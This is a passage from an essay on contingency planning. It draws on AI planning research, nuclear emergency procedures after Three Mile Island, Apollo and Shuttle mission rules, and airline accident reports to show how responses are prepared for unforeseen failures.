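Giving up any one of the three properties makes the problem easy. A complete decision tree is fast to use but exponentially large. A planner that recomputes the shortest plan before every action is small but may be very slow. The plan has to be the shortest because otherwise the executor can loop without reaching the goal. In Jonsson and Bäckström's example, the plan from one state begins by switching something on, and the plan from another state begins by switching it off. Either plan would reach the goal if followed to the end, but an executor that replans after each step flips the switch forever.

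An approved list of branches is small and fast, so it will be incomplete for hard problems. The database move is not necessarily a hard problem.

Compression also has limits for a single long plan. A *macro* is a named sequence of actions that a plan can use repeatedly. Counting from zero to 1,048,575 on a 20-bit binary counter takes 1,048,575 actions, but 20 macros can express them all. Each macro after the first runs the previous one, flips one more bit and runs the previous one again. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, showed that some solvable problems probably have no plan with a compact form, using macros or any other method, from which an executor can efficiently read off the actions. They also found restricted classes of problems where compact forms do exist.

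Macros have a more modest use in branching plans. If eight branches of the database plan end by restoring the old server to service, the company can write that sequence once and refer to it in each branch. The approver then reads it only once and can easily see where the branches differ.

### Choosing which branches to write

When a plan can't include every branch, the simplest criterion for choosing among them is probability. Goldman and Boddy's *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (1994) proposed leaving out unlikely outcomes as long as the plan still succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. If ε were 1 per cent for the database move, engineers could leave out branches for the rarest surprises as long as the probabilities of those surprises added up to no more than 1 per cent.

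But a rare surprise can do a lot of damage. Onder and Pollack, in *Handling Contingency Selection Using Goal Values* (1997), therefore multiplied the probability of each failure by the value of the goals it would forfeit. Their planner, Mahinur, first builds a plan without branches, then repeatedly adds a branch for the failure with the largest product. In their example, a factory must process a part (worth 100) and paint it (worth 560). Thirty per cent of parts have a flaw, and shipping a flawed part forfeits the 100, so the expected loss is 30. Painting fails 5 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is 28. Mahinur deals with the flaw first and adds an inspection. If painting were worth 700, its expected loss would be 35, and Mahinur would deal with the painting failure first.

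Choosing the branches took almost no time, but building them took much longer. On a test problem with three possible failures, planning with three branches took over 1,100 times as long as planning with one. Mahinur still greatly reduced the search by aiming directly at likely failures. On another problem, it examined 106 partial plans to reach a success probability of 87.5 per cent, while the older method C-Buridan examined 1,317. At 93.75 per cent, Mahinur examined 336 and C-Buridan ran out of memory. *Conditional, Probabilistic Planning* (Onder and Pollack, 1999) reported gains of several orders of magnitude with further improvements.

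The strongest evidence that a few branches can be enough comes from an automatic telescope. It observed stars in a set order, and each observation had to begin within a certain interval. Nobody could predict exactly how long the telescope would take to centre a star, so small delays added up until an observation missed its interval and the schedule broke. In *Just-In-Case Scheduling* (1994), Drummond, Bresina and Swanson had a program find the most likely break, write an alternative schedule for it, and repeat. They tested the results in simulations based on real observing data, with 1,000 runs for each version. The original schedule of 116 actions had a 40 per cent chance of breaking 14 per cent of the way through the night. With ten branches, the schedule lasted for 96 per cent of the night on average.

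The total size grew only in proportion to the number of branches, even though a typical night allowed around 10^57 different schedules. This was possible because the breaks clustered at a few points and were all caused by delay, which the program could estimate from past nights. If clouds or wind stopped the telescope, the system still had to compute a new schedule.

The best place for a branch is sometimes before the point where the plan is most likely to fail. *Incremental Contingency Planning*, by Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, deals with daily plans for Mars rovers, which typically receive messages from Earth once a day and need advance approval for risky actions. Suppose a rover has 20 units of energy and must perform two actions that use between 5 and 15 units each. The plan is most likely to fail during the second action, but by then there is no energy left for an alternative. A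 branch is more useful after the first action, when a rover that has used too much energy can still switch to a goal that needs less. Similarly, the best time to abandon a doubtful database move is before step 8, while customers can still place orders. Dearden and colleagues therefore estimated how much value a branch could add at each point, which also corrects an assumption in Mahinur's method that all failures are equally hard to recover from.

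All of these methods add one branch at a time, and the result may fall short of the best plan of its size. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2003) showed how to find the best plan with at most *k* branch points. They also worked on rover plans, which had to stay simple enough for scientists and mission staff to understand and change, and for engineers to simulate in the time available.

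Their method works backwards from the end of the plan. Let *b* be a belief state, now with a probability attached to each possible situation, and let *V*ₖ(*b*) be the best expected reward from *b* with *k* branch points left. At each moment the plan can do one of two things:

- perform an action *a* without looking, which gives its immediate reward plus *V*ₖ(*b* after *a*)
- look and branch, which gives the average of *V*ₖ₋₁(*b* after *o*) over the possible observations *o*, weighted by their probabilities

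*V*ₖ(*b*) is the larger of the two, using the best available action. With no branch points left, only the first option remains.

One test problem has a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door scores −10, opening the other scores 6, and listening scores −1 and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Without a branch, the best two-step plan is to listen twice, which scores −2. With one branch, the plan is to listen once and then open the door that seems safe, which scores 2.6 on average. On this problem and a small maze, the method was much faster than trying every possible plan. On a 10 × 10 grid it was slower, because it calculated values for many situations that the robot could not reach in the time allowed.

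Approvers who set such a limit should say whether it counts branch points in the whole plan or on each path. If each branch point has two exits, three branch points in the whole plan give at most four paths, while three on each path can give eight paths and a total of seven branch points.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Nuclear plant operators faced the same problem of combinations, and the industry dealt with it by changing what triggered each procedure. Before 1979, American plants typically had one emergency procedure for each type of accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a leaking tube, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they could choose a procedure. The procedures mostly assumed that accidents happened one at a time, but ten types of accident can form 45 pairs.

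On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had cut the power that held the valve open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The leak was at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, so the water level there rose even as the reactor lost water. But the plant's procedure for a loss of coolant listed a falling level among the symptoms. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

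In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plant owners to analyse accidents again, this time including multiple failures and operators' mistakes, and to improve their procedures. The industry developed symptom-based procedures, which operators choose by the readings they see and not by a diagnosis. In plants designed by Westinghouse, crews monitor six *critical safety functions*, in order of priority:

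1. keeping the chain reaction shut down
2. cooling the core
3. removing heat through the steam generators
4. keeping the reactor vessel intact
5. keeping the containment building intact
6. keeping the right amount of coolant in the system

For each function, a small decision tree leads from a few readings to a colour from green to red. If a function turns red, the crew leaves its current procedure and restores that function first. With this system, the crew at Three Mile Island would not have needed to know that a valve was stuck. The coolant's temperature and pressure showed that the water was close to boiling, and that alone would have been a reason to keep the emergency cooling running.

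Six functions with up to four colours each allow as many as 4,096 combinations. The crew deals with one function at a time, in order of priority, so eighteen restoration procedures were enough. This assumes, much as the twenty rules for the database do, that restoring one function will not ruin another. The assumption isn't quite true, since a flood of cold water cools the core but can strain the reactor vessel. The order of priority settles such conflicts in advance, in this case in favour of the core.

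The plants also kept procedures for some specific accidents. A crew that knows which steam generator has a broken tube can isolate that generator, which is quicker than waiting for a safety function to deteriorate. Crews still have to interpret conflicting readings.

The new procedures covered unforeseen causes much better than the old ones, but they depended on the plant's instruments and equipment. Operators cannot use a decision tree without readings, and at Fukushima in 2011 they lost power to most of their instruments. If every pump has failed, the tree still identifies the lost function, but the crew cannot carry out the main steps of the procedure it leads to. The emergency procedures were also meant to prevent serious damage to the core, so they offered little help once the core had begun to melt. The industry later wrote separate guidelines for that situation.

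## The record of mission rules in human spaceflight

Keyser wrote that NASA had analysed about 80 per cent of the problems Apollo crews met in flight, and documented a response, before the flight began. This estimate describes how many of the problems that occurred had a planned response, which can't be learned by counting the branches in a plan. Its value depends on how NASA wrote and tested the rules, and on what happened in the other 20 per cent of cases.

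### From policy to specific rules

Apollo had three kinds of mission rule. NASA headquarters wrote general rules on how to prepare, coordinate and review all the others. The director of flight operations and the flight directors, who led the controllers in Houston, set the policy for a mission in flight operations rules. Individual controllers then wrote specific rules, each stating what to do about a particular failure.

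NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) shows the layers clearly. The top layer put the crew's safety before the mission's objectives. An operations rule therefore required two ways of getting the spacecraft out of Earth orbit, and called for an early return if one more failure could leave the crew with none. Specific rules covered individual batteries, valves and radios. NASA printed these in four columns: the failure, the phase of flight, the ruling, and notes on cues. The failure and the phase of flight together form the trigger.

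Because a single faulty sensor could set off a trigger by mistake, controllers needed two independent indications, where possible, before they asked the crew to abort. The crew normally needed two cues as well. During the countdown, controllers confirmed the failure of any mandatory item before they requested a hold. In the last minute, they requested a cutoff without confirming the failure because there was no time.

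According to Keyser, planners often wrote a mission rule because they couldn't satisfy a safety constraint by changing the design of the mission. If a rule couldn't satisfy the constraint either, NASA sometimes had to change the flight path or the way the crew used a system.

The rules also included go/no-go points, at which controllers decided whether to commit the crew to the next, usually more dangerous, phase. Before the burn into lunar orbit, for instance, the main spacecraft needed working backups for all its critical systems, and enough supplies to get home even if it lost a tank in lunar orbit. Otherwise it would fly round the Moon and return.

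Go/no-go points help limit the number of branches. Before the burn, a controller only had to check whether the spacecraft met the criteria at that point, and did not need a separate rule for every combination of earlier problems. The twenty database rules work only if earlier surprises do not affect later steps, and a go/no-go check comes close to testing that condition.

NASA kept revising the Apollo 11 mission rules until shortly before launch. It issued an edition on 16 April 1969 so that simulations could test the rules, and a final edition on 16 May. The second revision of that final edition, on 3 July, replaced more than sixty pages, thirteen days before launch. The limits for declaring the lander's backup guidance system unusable during ascent were still marked "TBD" (to be determined). O'Neill, in *Plan, Train, and Fly*, also counts about 1,100 changes to the flight plan and crew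 checklists in the last two months. The crew, controllers and engineers checked every one, which led NASA to adopt a formal system for controlling changes.

### The rule on lost telemetry

Apollo 11's rule on lunar module telemetry, which Keyser reproduced, shows how much the right action can depend on timing. If the ground lost all telemetry from the lander, the crew was to respond as follows:

| Phase of flight | Action |
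|---|---|
| Docked to the main spacecraft | Continue the mission |
| Undocked, before the powered descent | Return to the main spacecraft |
| Powered descent, before low gate | Abort and dock as soon as practicable |
| Powered descent, after low gate | Continue and land |
| On the lunar surface | Lift off at the next launch opportunity |

Low gate was the point, about 500 feet up, where the crew began flying by hand. The crew could stay on the surface if the ground lost only part of the telemetry.

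NASA's general policy for failures also depended on when they occurred during the descent. For the first five minutes, the lander could return to orbit on its descent engine alone, so NASA preferred to abort. After that, NASA preferred to land and then take off from the surface. The telemetry rule departed from this policy by requiring an abort at any point up to low gate. NASA had decided in advance that specific rules took precedence over general ones.

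A dispute between astronauts and controllers shaped the rule on telemetry during descent. The controllers' first draft required telemetry throughout, and they accepted gaps only after simulations. That draft could have forced the crew to abort a safe landing, and nobody could have discovered this by checking its wording.

### What the 80 per cent figure means

Keyser's figure covers all problems in flight, "both large and small", but he didn't explain how he counted them or how severe they were. A failed lamp and an exploding tank may each count as one problem, so the figure could be the same even if the rules covered the common faults and missed the rare dangerous ones. Keyser also didn't report how often the documented response was right, so the rules may have prescribed the wrong response to some of the 80 per cent. He handled comments and suggestions on the Apollo 11 rules, so he was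 not a detached observer.

O'Neill, a former director of mission operations at the Johnson Space Center, gives no figure but similarly reports that missions seldom went exactly as planned, and that crews and controllers handled most eventualities with established procedures, procedures refined in training, and ingenuity.

Even if the 80 per cent figure is accurate, most flights would have at least one problem that the rules don't cover. If each problem independently has an 80 per cent chance of having a prepared response, the chance that the rules cover every problem is 41 per cent for a flight with four problems and 11 per cent for a flight with ten.

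According to Keyser, crews and controllers "readily" solved the problems that no rule covered, using the same reasoning they had used to write the rules. He still preferred having a rule, because in flight there was little or no time to review, simulate and rewrite a new response. But he thought that writing the rules had trained people to find new responses. This is plausible, though he had no comparison group of controllers who had only read the finished rules. If he was right, someone who carries out rules that others wrote misses much of their benefit.

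### The Apollo 11 computer alarms

Fifteen days before the first Moon landing, a simulation exposed a missing rule. Richard Koos, who ran the simulations, set off a computer alarm during a practice descent, and the guidance officer, Steve Bales, called for an abort although the landing could have continued. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control*, flight director Gene Kranz ordered Bales and Jack Garman, a computer specialist, to go through every possible computer error and decide which required an abort. Garman wrote out the alarms and correct responses by hand, and the sheet went into the manual at the last minute.

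The rule book of 3 July listed nine trajectory and guidance reasons for ending the powered descent, none of them a computer alarm. Another rule classed the computer as temporarily unfit to control a manoeuvre after a "computer program failure", but didn't specify which alarms counted as one. Space Rocket History's *Apollo 11* (2022), a podcast episode, credits Bales with a new entry in the rule book that excluded alarms 1201 and 1202 from the reasons to abort.

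Both alarms occurred on the real descent, the first about five minutes after ignition, according to the first-hand account in American Spacecraft's *This Is Mission Control*. The alarms meant that the computer was overloaded and was dropping less important tasks. O'Neill attributes the overload to the rendezvous radar, which the crew had switched on in addition to the landing radar. Garman's sheet, reproduced in *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*, included both codes. The controllers still had to check that the computer was completing its critical tasks before they told the crew to continue.

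O'Neill places the simulated alarm in the preparations for Apollo 10, but he agrees that a simulation led controllers to study the alarms. Keyser presumably counted the alarms among the 80 per cent. Without the simulation they would have belonged to the other 20 per cent, and Bales would have had to work out what an unfamiliar code meant during the descent. The figure therefore partly reflects the work of people like Koos, whose job was to find situations the rules did not cover.

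### Apollo 12 and Apollo 13

Apollo 12 came close to an abort trigger soon after lift-off. Kranz and Covington write in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* that lightning disconnected all three of the spacecraft's fuel cells, its main source of electricity, and left two batteries carrying the main load. Four months earlier, the Apollo 11 rules had listed the loss of three fuel cells and one battery as a reason to abort a launch. But Apollo 12's fuel cells still worked, and a rule that treated disconnected cells as lost would have ended the mission unnecessarily. John Aaron, the controller responsible for the electrical system, recognised the garbled readings from an earlier test and named a little-known switch that restored the telemetry. The crew then reconnected the fuel cells and flew on to the Moon.

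In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the main spacecraft lost its oxygen supply and nearly all its power. The three astronauts moved into the lander, which could normally support two people for about two days, and depended on it for almost four days.

Parts of the response to the Apollo 13 accident already existed. Nine months earlier, the Apollo 11 rules had allowed the crew to use the lander for backup communications on the way to the Moon. If the main engine failed at a course correction, the rules provided for using the lander's engine to put both craft on a path around the Moon. But using the lander as a lifeboat for days, with the main spacecraft switched off, meant combining and rewriting procedures written for other situations. Engineers and astronauts on the ground tried the new versions in simulators. O'Neill recalls that controllers then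 had to dictate everything to the crew.

One of the procedures was for removing carbon dioxide. The lander had too few of the lithium hydroxide canisters that absorb the gas, and the main spacecraft's canisters didn't fit. Controllers talked the astronauts through building an adapter from materials including tape and flight plan covers.

"Readily" is an odd word for the Apollo 13 rescue, which took the whole flight control and engineering organisation several days and depended on having that time, a working radio and duplicate equipment on the ground. But Apollo 13 may account for only a few of the problems in Keyser's 20 per cent.

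### Shuttle and Space Station rules

The rules grew a great deal after Apollo. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) contains only the rules specific to one Shuttle mission, STS-120, and the work that followed it on the Space Station. Its section on flight operations alone is more than 150 pages long. Controllers used the annex with four generic volumes, which covered the Shuttle, the Station, joint operations, and Russian spacecraft visiting the Station. Where the annex conflicted with the first three, it took precedence for that mission only. NASA changed about forty of the annex's rules between May 2007 and the final version in September.

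By 1988, NASA was also printing the reasons under the rules. The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* reproduces the Shuttle rule on landing weather, which limited the crosswind to 12 knots because the Shuttle became hard to handle at that point in simulations. If one of the power units for the Shuttle's hydraulics had failed, the limit dropped to 10 knots, because losing a second unit would weaken the steering and brakes.

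Recorded reasons are most useful when circumstances change. The same rule normally required good visibility, but dropped the requirement for some emergency landings after an engine failure, provided two navigation aids were working. The alternative was to keep the remaining engines running with their automatic shutdown limits disabled, which NASA considered more dangerous than landing without good visibility. Someone needs to know what the visibility limit protects against to compare these risks and decide when to give it up.

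NASA also prepared for events that no rule covered. Under a "good sense rule" in the preliminary launch criteria of the time, a weather officer who saw a hazard that violated none of the listed limits was to report it to the launch director, who could hold the launch. NASA's *Flight Director Console Handbook* (2006) has a checklist for operating a "Tiger Team", a group of specialists called together to solve a difficult problem. Such a team did much of the improvising on Apollo 13. A checklist can save time in assembling the right people, though it can't supply the solution in advance.

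### The flight director's authority

The Apollo 11 rules left room for judgement even where a rule applied. After analysing the flight, the flight director could take "any necessary action required for the successful completion of the mission". The commander could do whatever he considered essential for the crew's safety. If the spacecraft lost contact with Earth, he also took over direction of the mission, though within the rules.

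Under this clause, a named person decided what to do when the rules did not cover an event. This gave the executor far more freedom than "stop and ask", but NASA entrusted it to people who had helped to write the rules and had rehearsed them for months. The Apollo record therefore provides little evidence of how such a clause would work for an executor without that preparation. On the Shuttle, the flight control team still worked within the authority set by the flight rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allowed the commander to use any reasonable and necessary means, including physical force, to protect the vehicle.

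### Missions too far away to ask

All these crews could normally talk to Earth with little delay. Even at the Moon, a question and its answer spend less than three seconds in transit. Between Earth and Mars they take about 6 to 45 minutes, depending on where the planets are. Apollo 13's crew could have waited that long for the adapter instructions, but Apollo 11's crew could not have waited that long for an answer about their alarms, because the whole powered descent lasted only about 12 minutes.

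*Minimum Equipment Lists, Flight Rules and ... Past, Present and Future* (2012) considered how flight rules might work on a Mars mission with minimal support from the ground, and suggested software to help the crew comply with them. The software could quickly find the relevant rule and point out conflicts between rules. It would be less help with a problem like Apollo 13's, where the crew needs a procedure that doesn't exist yet. An uncrewed probe can often switch to a safe mode and wait for instructions, but a crew that is landing or running out of air has to act before instructions from Earth arrive. A Mars crew would therefore need to have much of the knowledge and authority that stayed in Houston during Apollo.

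## Pilots' reports and accident investigations: when the checklist does not fit

Apollo's controllers spent months writing and rehearsing the rules they later used. Airline pilots mostly rely on emergency procedures that other people wrote, and they practise only some of them. Airliners also fly far more often than spacecraft, so pilots and accident investigators have described many more cases in which the approved response didn't fit the event.

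### How a quick reference handbook works

A quick reference handbook collects an aircraft's non-normal checklists, on paper or on a cockpit screen. Barbara Burian, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, interviewed more than 50 crew members and compared checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines. According to Burian, in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, a checklist can contain actions, information that bears on those actions, and decision points that direct the crew to the section for their circumstances. Crews normally use it like this:

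1. A warning appears, or the pilots notice a symptom such as smoke. One pilot concentrates on flying.
2. If the problem is very urgent, the crew carries out the first few steps from memory.
3. The other pilot finds the checklist and works through it, choosing a section at each decision point.
4. The checklist ends when the crew has fixed or isolated the fault, or with an instruction such as to land at the nearest suitable airport.

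Pilots can pick the wrong checklist or fail to find the right one. A low oil pressure alert can lead them to the low oil pressure checklist when the engine has actually stopped. In 1980 the crew of a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of the handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. Some newer aircraft use sensors to detect the fault and automatically display the matching checklist.

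Most checklists and most training deal with one fault at a time. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, describe simulator sessions in which instructors present one malfunction after another, often resetting the simulator before the crew has finished handling the last one. A handbook of 100 checklists would need another 4,950 to cover every pair of faults. Burian and her colleagues point out that pilots would then struggle to find the right checklist, or even to remember that it existed. Extra branches therefore take up the executor's time in an emergency as well as the approver's time beforehand.

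### What pilots reported

The best-known figures on how well crews cope come from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots can send accounts of incidents. For *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) searched for reports from January 1999 to July 2000 and found slightly more than 250. They kept 107, because most of the others were about navigation mistakes. A team of researchers and airline pilots reviewed the reports, and Burian and colleagues later published these counts:

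| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| Total | 25 | 82 | 107 |

A textbook emergency generally involved a single malfunction that pilots often practise in the simulator and for which a good checklist exists. Of these emergencies, 86 per cent went well, compared with only 7 per cent of the others.

Pilots file these reports voluntarily, usually when something has gone wrong, and nobody checks whether the accounts are accurate. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often crews mishandle emergencies. "Not handled well" covers problems with the checklists and other materials, as well as mistakes by the crew or other people, and doesn't mean that the aircraft crashed.

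This grading also exaggerates the contrast between the two rows. If a checklist is missing or badly written, the emergency doesn't count as textbook, and the same defect can put it in the "not handled well" column. I would still expect a large difference without this overlap, since practice surely helps, but the table doesn't show how large.

The individual reports are more useful for seeing how checklists fail. One crew couldn't find a checklist for landing gear that wouldn't retract. Another lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and used a checklist meant for flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. A smoke checklist that worked in the air switched off the main electronics cooling fan when a crew used it on the ground. One pilot went through the procedure for stuck landing gear six times in a row. Many pilots seemed to have no guidance on how many times to repeat a procedure,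 whereas the database plan sets a limit of "at most three times".

Such cases also occur outside these 107 reports. Burian cites a 2002 study by Michel Tremaud, which found that incidents reported to a major aircraft manufacturer quite often went beyond the published procedures.

### United 232: no checklist for the failure

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a disk in its tail engine broke apart. The failure disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces, whereas crews trained for the loss of two.

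The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) that the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too unlikely to need a procedure. Yet in 1985 a Boeing 747 in Japan had lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a bulkhead failed, and more than 500 people had died. Backup systems make a total loss very unlikely only if no single event can damage them all.

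The crew began with the checklist for shutting down an engine, but it didn't restore control. When the captain reduced thrust on one of the two remaining engines, the aircraft rolled level, so the crew began steering with the throttles. They radioed United's maintenance base, which had no new instructions for them. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit and operated the two throttles while the captain and first officer worked the flight controls.

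The aircraft rose and sank about once a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. After 44 minutes the crew reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and another died a month later.

The NTSB then had experienced DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point separately, but hardly ever all at once. The NTSB concluded that crews couldn't be trained to make the landing. Douglas, the manufacturer, sent airlines some advice on flying without hydraulics, but the main remedy was a valve that the regulator ordered for every DC-10. It would close automatically if the third hydraulic system began to lose fluid, leaving the crew with some control.

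The regulator changed the design here because nobody could write a reliable procedure. Apollo's planners often couldn't change the design, so they wrote a mission rule instead. An approver who finds a gap in a plan should consider whether the design can be changed before asking for another branch.

### US Airways 1549: a checklist for high altitude

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above the ground, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

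The crew used the Engine Dual Failure checklist, which the NTSB agreed was the closest match in the handbook. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, on the reasoning that its aircraft spent most of their time at high altitude. The checklist was three pages long and had three parts:

- Part 1 covered attempts to restart the engines.
- Part 2 covered what to do next, depending on whether a restart had succeeded.
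- Part 3 covered a forced landing or a landing on water.

The crew completed only about a third of the checklist and never reached the part on landing on water, which was the most relevant. They were too low and slow to reach the recommended restart speed of 300 knots. The first officer also spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to restart from the cockpit. In a later letter, the NTSB wrote that it was unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such complex engine problems. The crew could easily observe the condition that triggered the checklist, but they could not see whether the engines were too damaged to restart, which determined whether part 1 was worth doing.

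The captain made one important change to the order of the checklist by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that supplies electricity, immediately after the bird strike. In the checklist, this step came after failed attempts to restart the engines, and the crew never got that far. Starting the unit early kept the electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

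The checklist was long partly because Airbus had copied the steps for landing on water into it in 2005. Those steps had been in a separate checklist, and crews had found it hard to switch from one procedure to another. Referring to a shared sequence, as the database plan does, gives the approver less to read but forces the executor to switch procedures during the emergency.

Copying steps from one checklist into another can also leave some out. The separate checklist included a step to switch off the ground proximity warnings, but the combined one did not. During the last 300 feet of Flight 1549, these warnings sounded 15 times and probably suppressed the warning that the aircraft was flying too slowly. The omission made no difference on this flight because the crew had no time for that part of the checklist.

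The NTSB recommended that regulators require a separate checklist for a dual engine failure at low altitude. It also asked for guidelines on checklist design, covering length, the order of critical steps, and "gates". A gate is a condition inside a checklist that lets the crew leave a branch that no longer fits, for example by going to step 27 if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet.

The NTSB also wanted pilots to train for the low-altitude case. US Airways' simulator exercise had started at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine running again, so pilots never had to decide where to land without power.

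### Many checklists at once

In some emergencies, nearly every fault has a checklist, but the crew has far too many checklists toCOMPLETE. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 as it levelled off at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out of the cabin and died. The pilots estimated that they completed all or significant parts of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before landing, an average of one every 46 seconds.

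The crew did most of this from memory. One of the pilots told Burian and colleagues that she consulted the printed checklists only twice, for the landing speed and, after landing, to finish the evacuation. No checklist covered the whole situation, so the crew had to decide which steps mattered. Fatigue cracks had weakened the fuselage, so the main changes after the accident concerned the inspection and repair of ageing aircraft.

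The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had more time. On 4 November 2010, one of the four engines of their Airbus A380 burst as they climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris damaged about 650 wires, according to a summary by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, and warning messages filled the cockpit display. The system was designed to show the right procedure for each fault, and it showed the crew dozens. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the crew completed the required actions for the many system failures and landed safely back in Singapore.

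The crew spent about 50 minutes on the initial procedures while the aircraft remained controllable. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit because two senior captains were on board to carry out checks. Several messages called for the crew to move fuel to correct an imbalance, but they decided not to because the fuel system was damaged and they doubted its integrity. Each procedure was designed for an aircraft whose other systems worked, and the pilots had reason to think that theirs didn't. The database plan's rule for step 7 had the same weakness.

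The remedies again focused on the machine. Rolls-Royce changed the engine's software to shut the engine down before this kind of failure could burst a disk. The ATSB found that the damage was greater than the manufacturer had modelled in its safety analysis, and asked the European and American regulators to account for this in their guidance. That guidance affects which combinations of faults designers consider, so it could also improve future checklists.

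### Swissair 111: a slow checklist and a fast fire

On 2 September 1998, a Swissair MD-11 left New York for Geneva with 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair Flight 111 Abbreviated Investigation Chronology* puts the first unusual smell in the cockpit about 53 minutes after take-off. About three and a half minutes later, the pilots saw smoke, declared an urgent situation and received clearance to fly directly to Halifax, 56 nautical miles away. They first thought the smoke came from the air conditioning. They later turned away from the airport to dump fuel while still working on the smoke problem. About 20 minutes after the first smell, the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

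The crew mostly followed the approved procedures. Investigators estimated that the applicable checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes, so a crew could follow it correctly and still run out of time. No regulation required a smoke checklist to be fast enough to stop a fire from developing.

Swissair had separate checklists for smoke from the air conditioning and smoke of unknown origin. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report* explains that the manufacturer had combined the two in its operating manual in 1993. Swissair kept both because the checklist for unknown smoke cut power to many services and made the aircraft harder to fly. It wanted pilots to use the milder checklist only if they were completely certain that the smoke came from the air conditioning. The reasoning was sensible, but the choice of checklist depended on a hidden cause that pilots could only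 infer from a smell or a little smoke.

The airline also tried to keep each procedure on one page. To fit the unknown-smoke checklist, it printed the notes in smaller type than official guidelines recommended. This made the checklist look short but did not reduce the time its steps took.

A faster checklist might not have saved the flight. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that, from any point after the first smell, the crew could not have landed at Halifax before the fire made a safe landing impossible. But the crew could not have known this at the time, and a different fire might have left a few minutes to spare.

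A simple rule to land immediately at any smell of smoke would cause many unnecessary emergency landings. Burian and colleagues cite a study that found 200 false cargo smoke alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999. When a serious fire does develop, the crew has little time, an average of 17 minutes after detection according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). A crew that waits until it is sure may therefore use up most of that time.

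After the accident, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that regulators require smoke checklists that crews can complete quickly enough to reduce the risk of a fire starting or continuing. Manufacturers, airlines and pilots then worked with the Flight Safety Foundation on a shorter template, published in 2005, that included considerations for an immediate landing. Burian suggests repeating the instruction to abandon the checklist at several points, in case the smoke becomes uncontrollable or the aircraft is about to land. Such instructions let the crew act on the danger before completing the diagnosis.

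### Leaving the checklist

Manufacturers accept that their handbooks have gaps. Boeing tells crews that it can't provide a checklist for every conceivable situation, that they may have to combine parts of several checklists after multiple failures, and that the captain must judge the safest course. It discourages troubleshooting beyond the published steps unless completing them leaves the crew in an unacceptable situation. Airbus gives its pilots an order of priority, "fly, navigate, communicate", and tells them to take action if things don't go as expected. Like the critical safety functions in a nuclear plant, these priorities apply even when nobody knows what has failed.

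Captains also have legal authority to deviate from procedures in an emergency, but the successful improvisations on Flights 1549 and 32 make deviation look safer than it is. Burian describes a Boeing 727 flight in 1996 on which an air conditioning unit shut down. Without consulting the checklist, the flight engineer opened a valve that the procedure required him to close. The cabin lost pressure, and he, the captain and a flight attendant briefly lost consciousness. The first officer had put on his oxygen mask at once and landed the plane.

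In January 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 had trouble with the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps control pitch. They completed the relevant checklists without solving the problem and kept troubleshooting, which apparently made the aircraft harder to control. It crashed into the Pacific, killing everyone on board. Burian recommends that checklists for faults like this include warnings against specific further actions and instructions for what to do if the listed steps fail.

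Few checklists do the latter, and those that do usually call for landing at the nearest suitable airport. Commercial pressure can work against this default action. Before the crash, Flight 261's dispatcher told the captain that landing in Los Angeles instead of San Francisco would probably delay the flight by an hour to an hour and a half. Burian and colleagues think the dispatcher probably didn't understand how serious the problem was. The captain replied that he was worried about flying past suitable airports.

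## Simulator experiments with unexpected emergencies

Flight 261's crew might have fared better with a checklist that told them when to stop troubleshooting, but we can't tell from a single accident. In a simulator, researchers can give many crews the same emergency and change one thing, such as whether the crews have a checklist or know what is coming. Most experiments so far have involved no more than 20 people or teams, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

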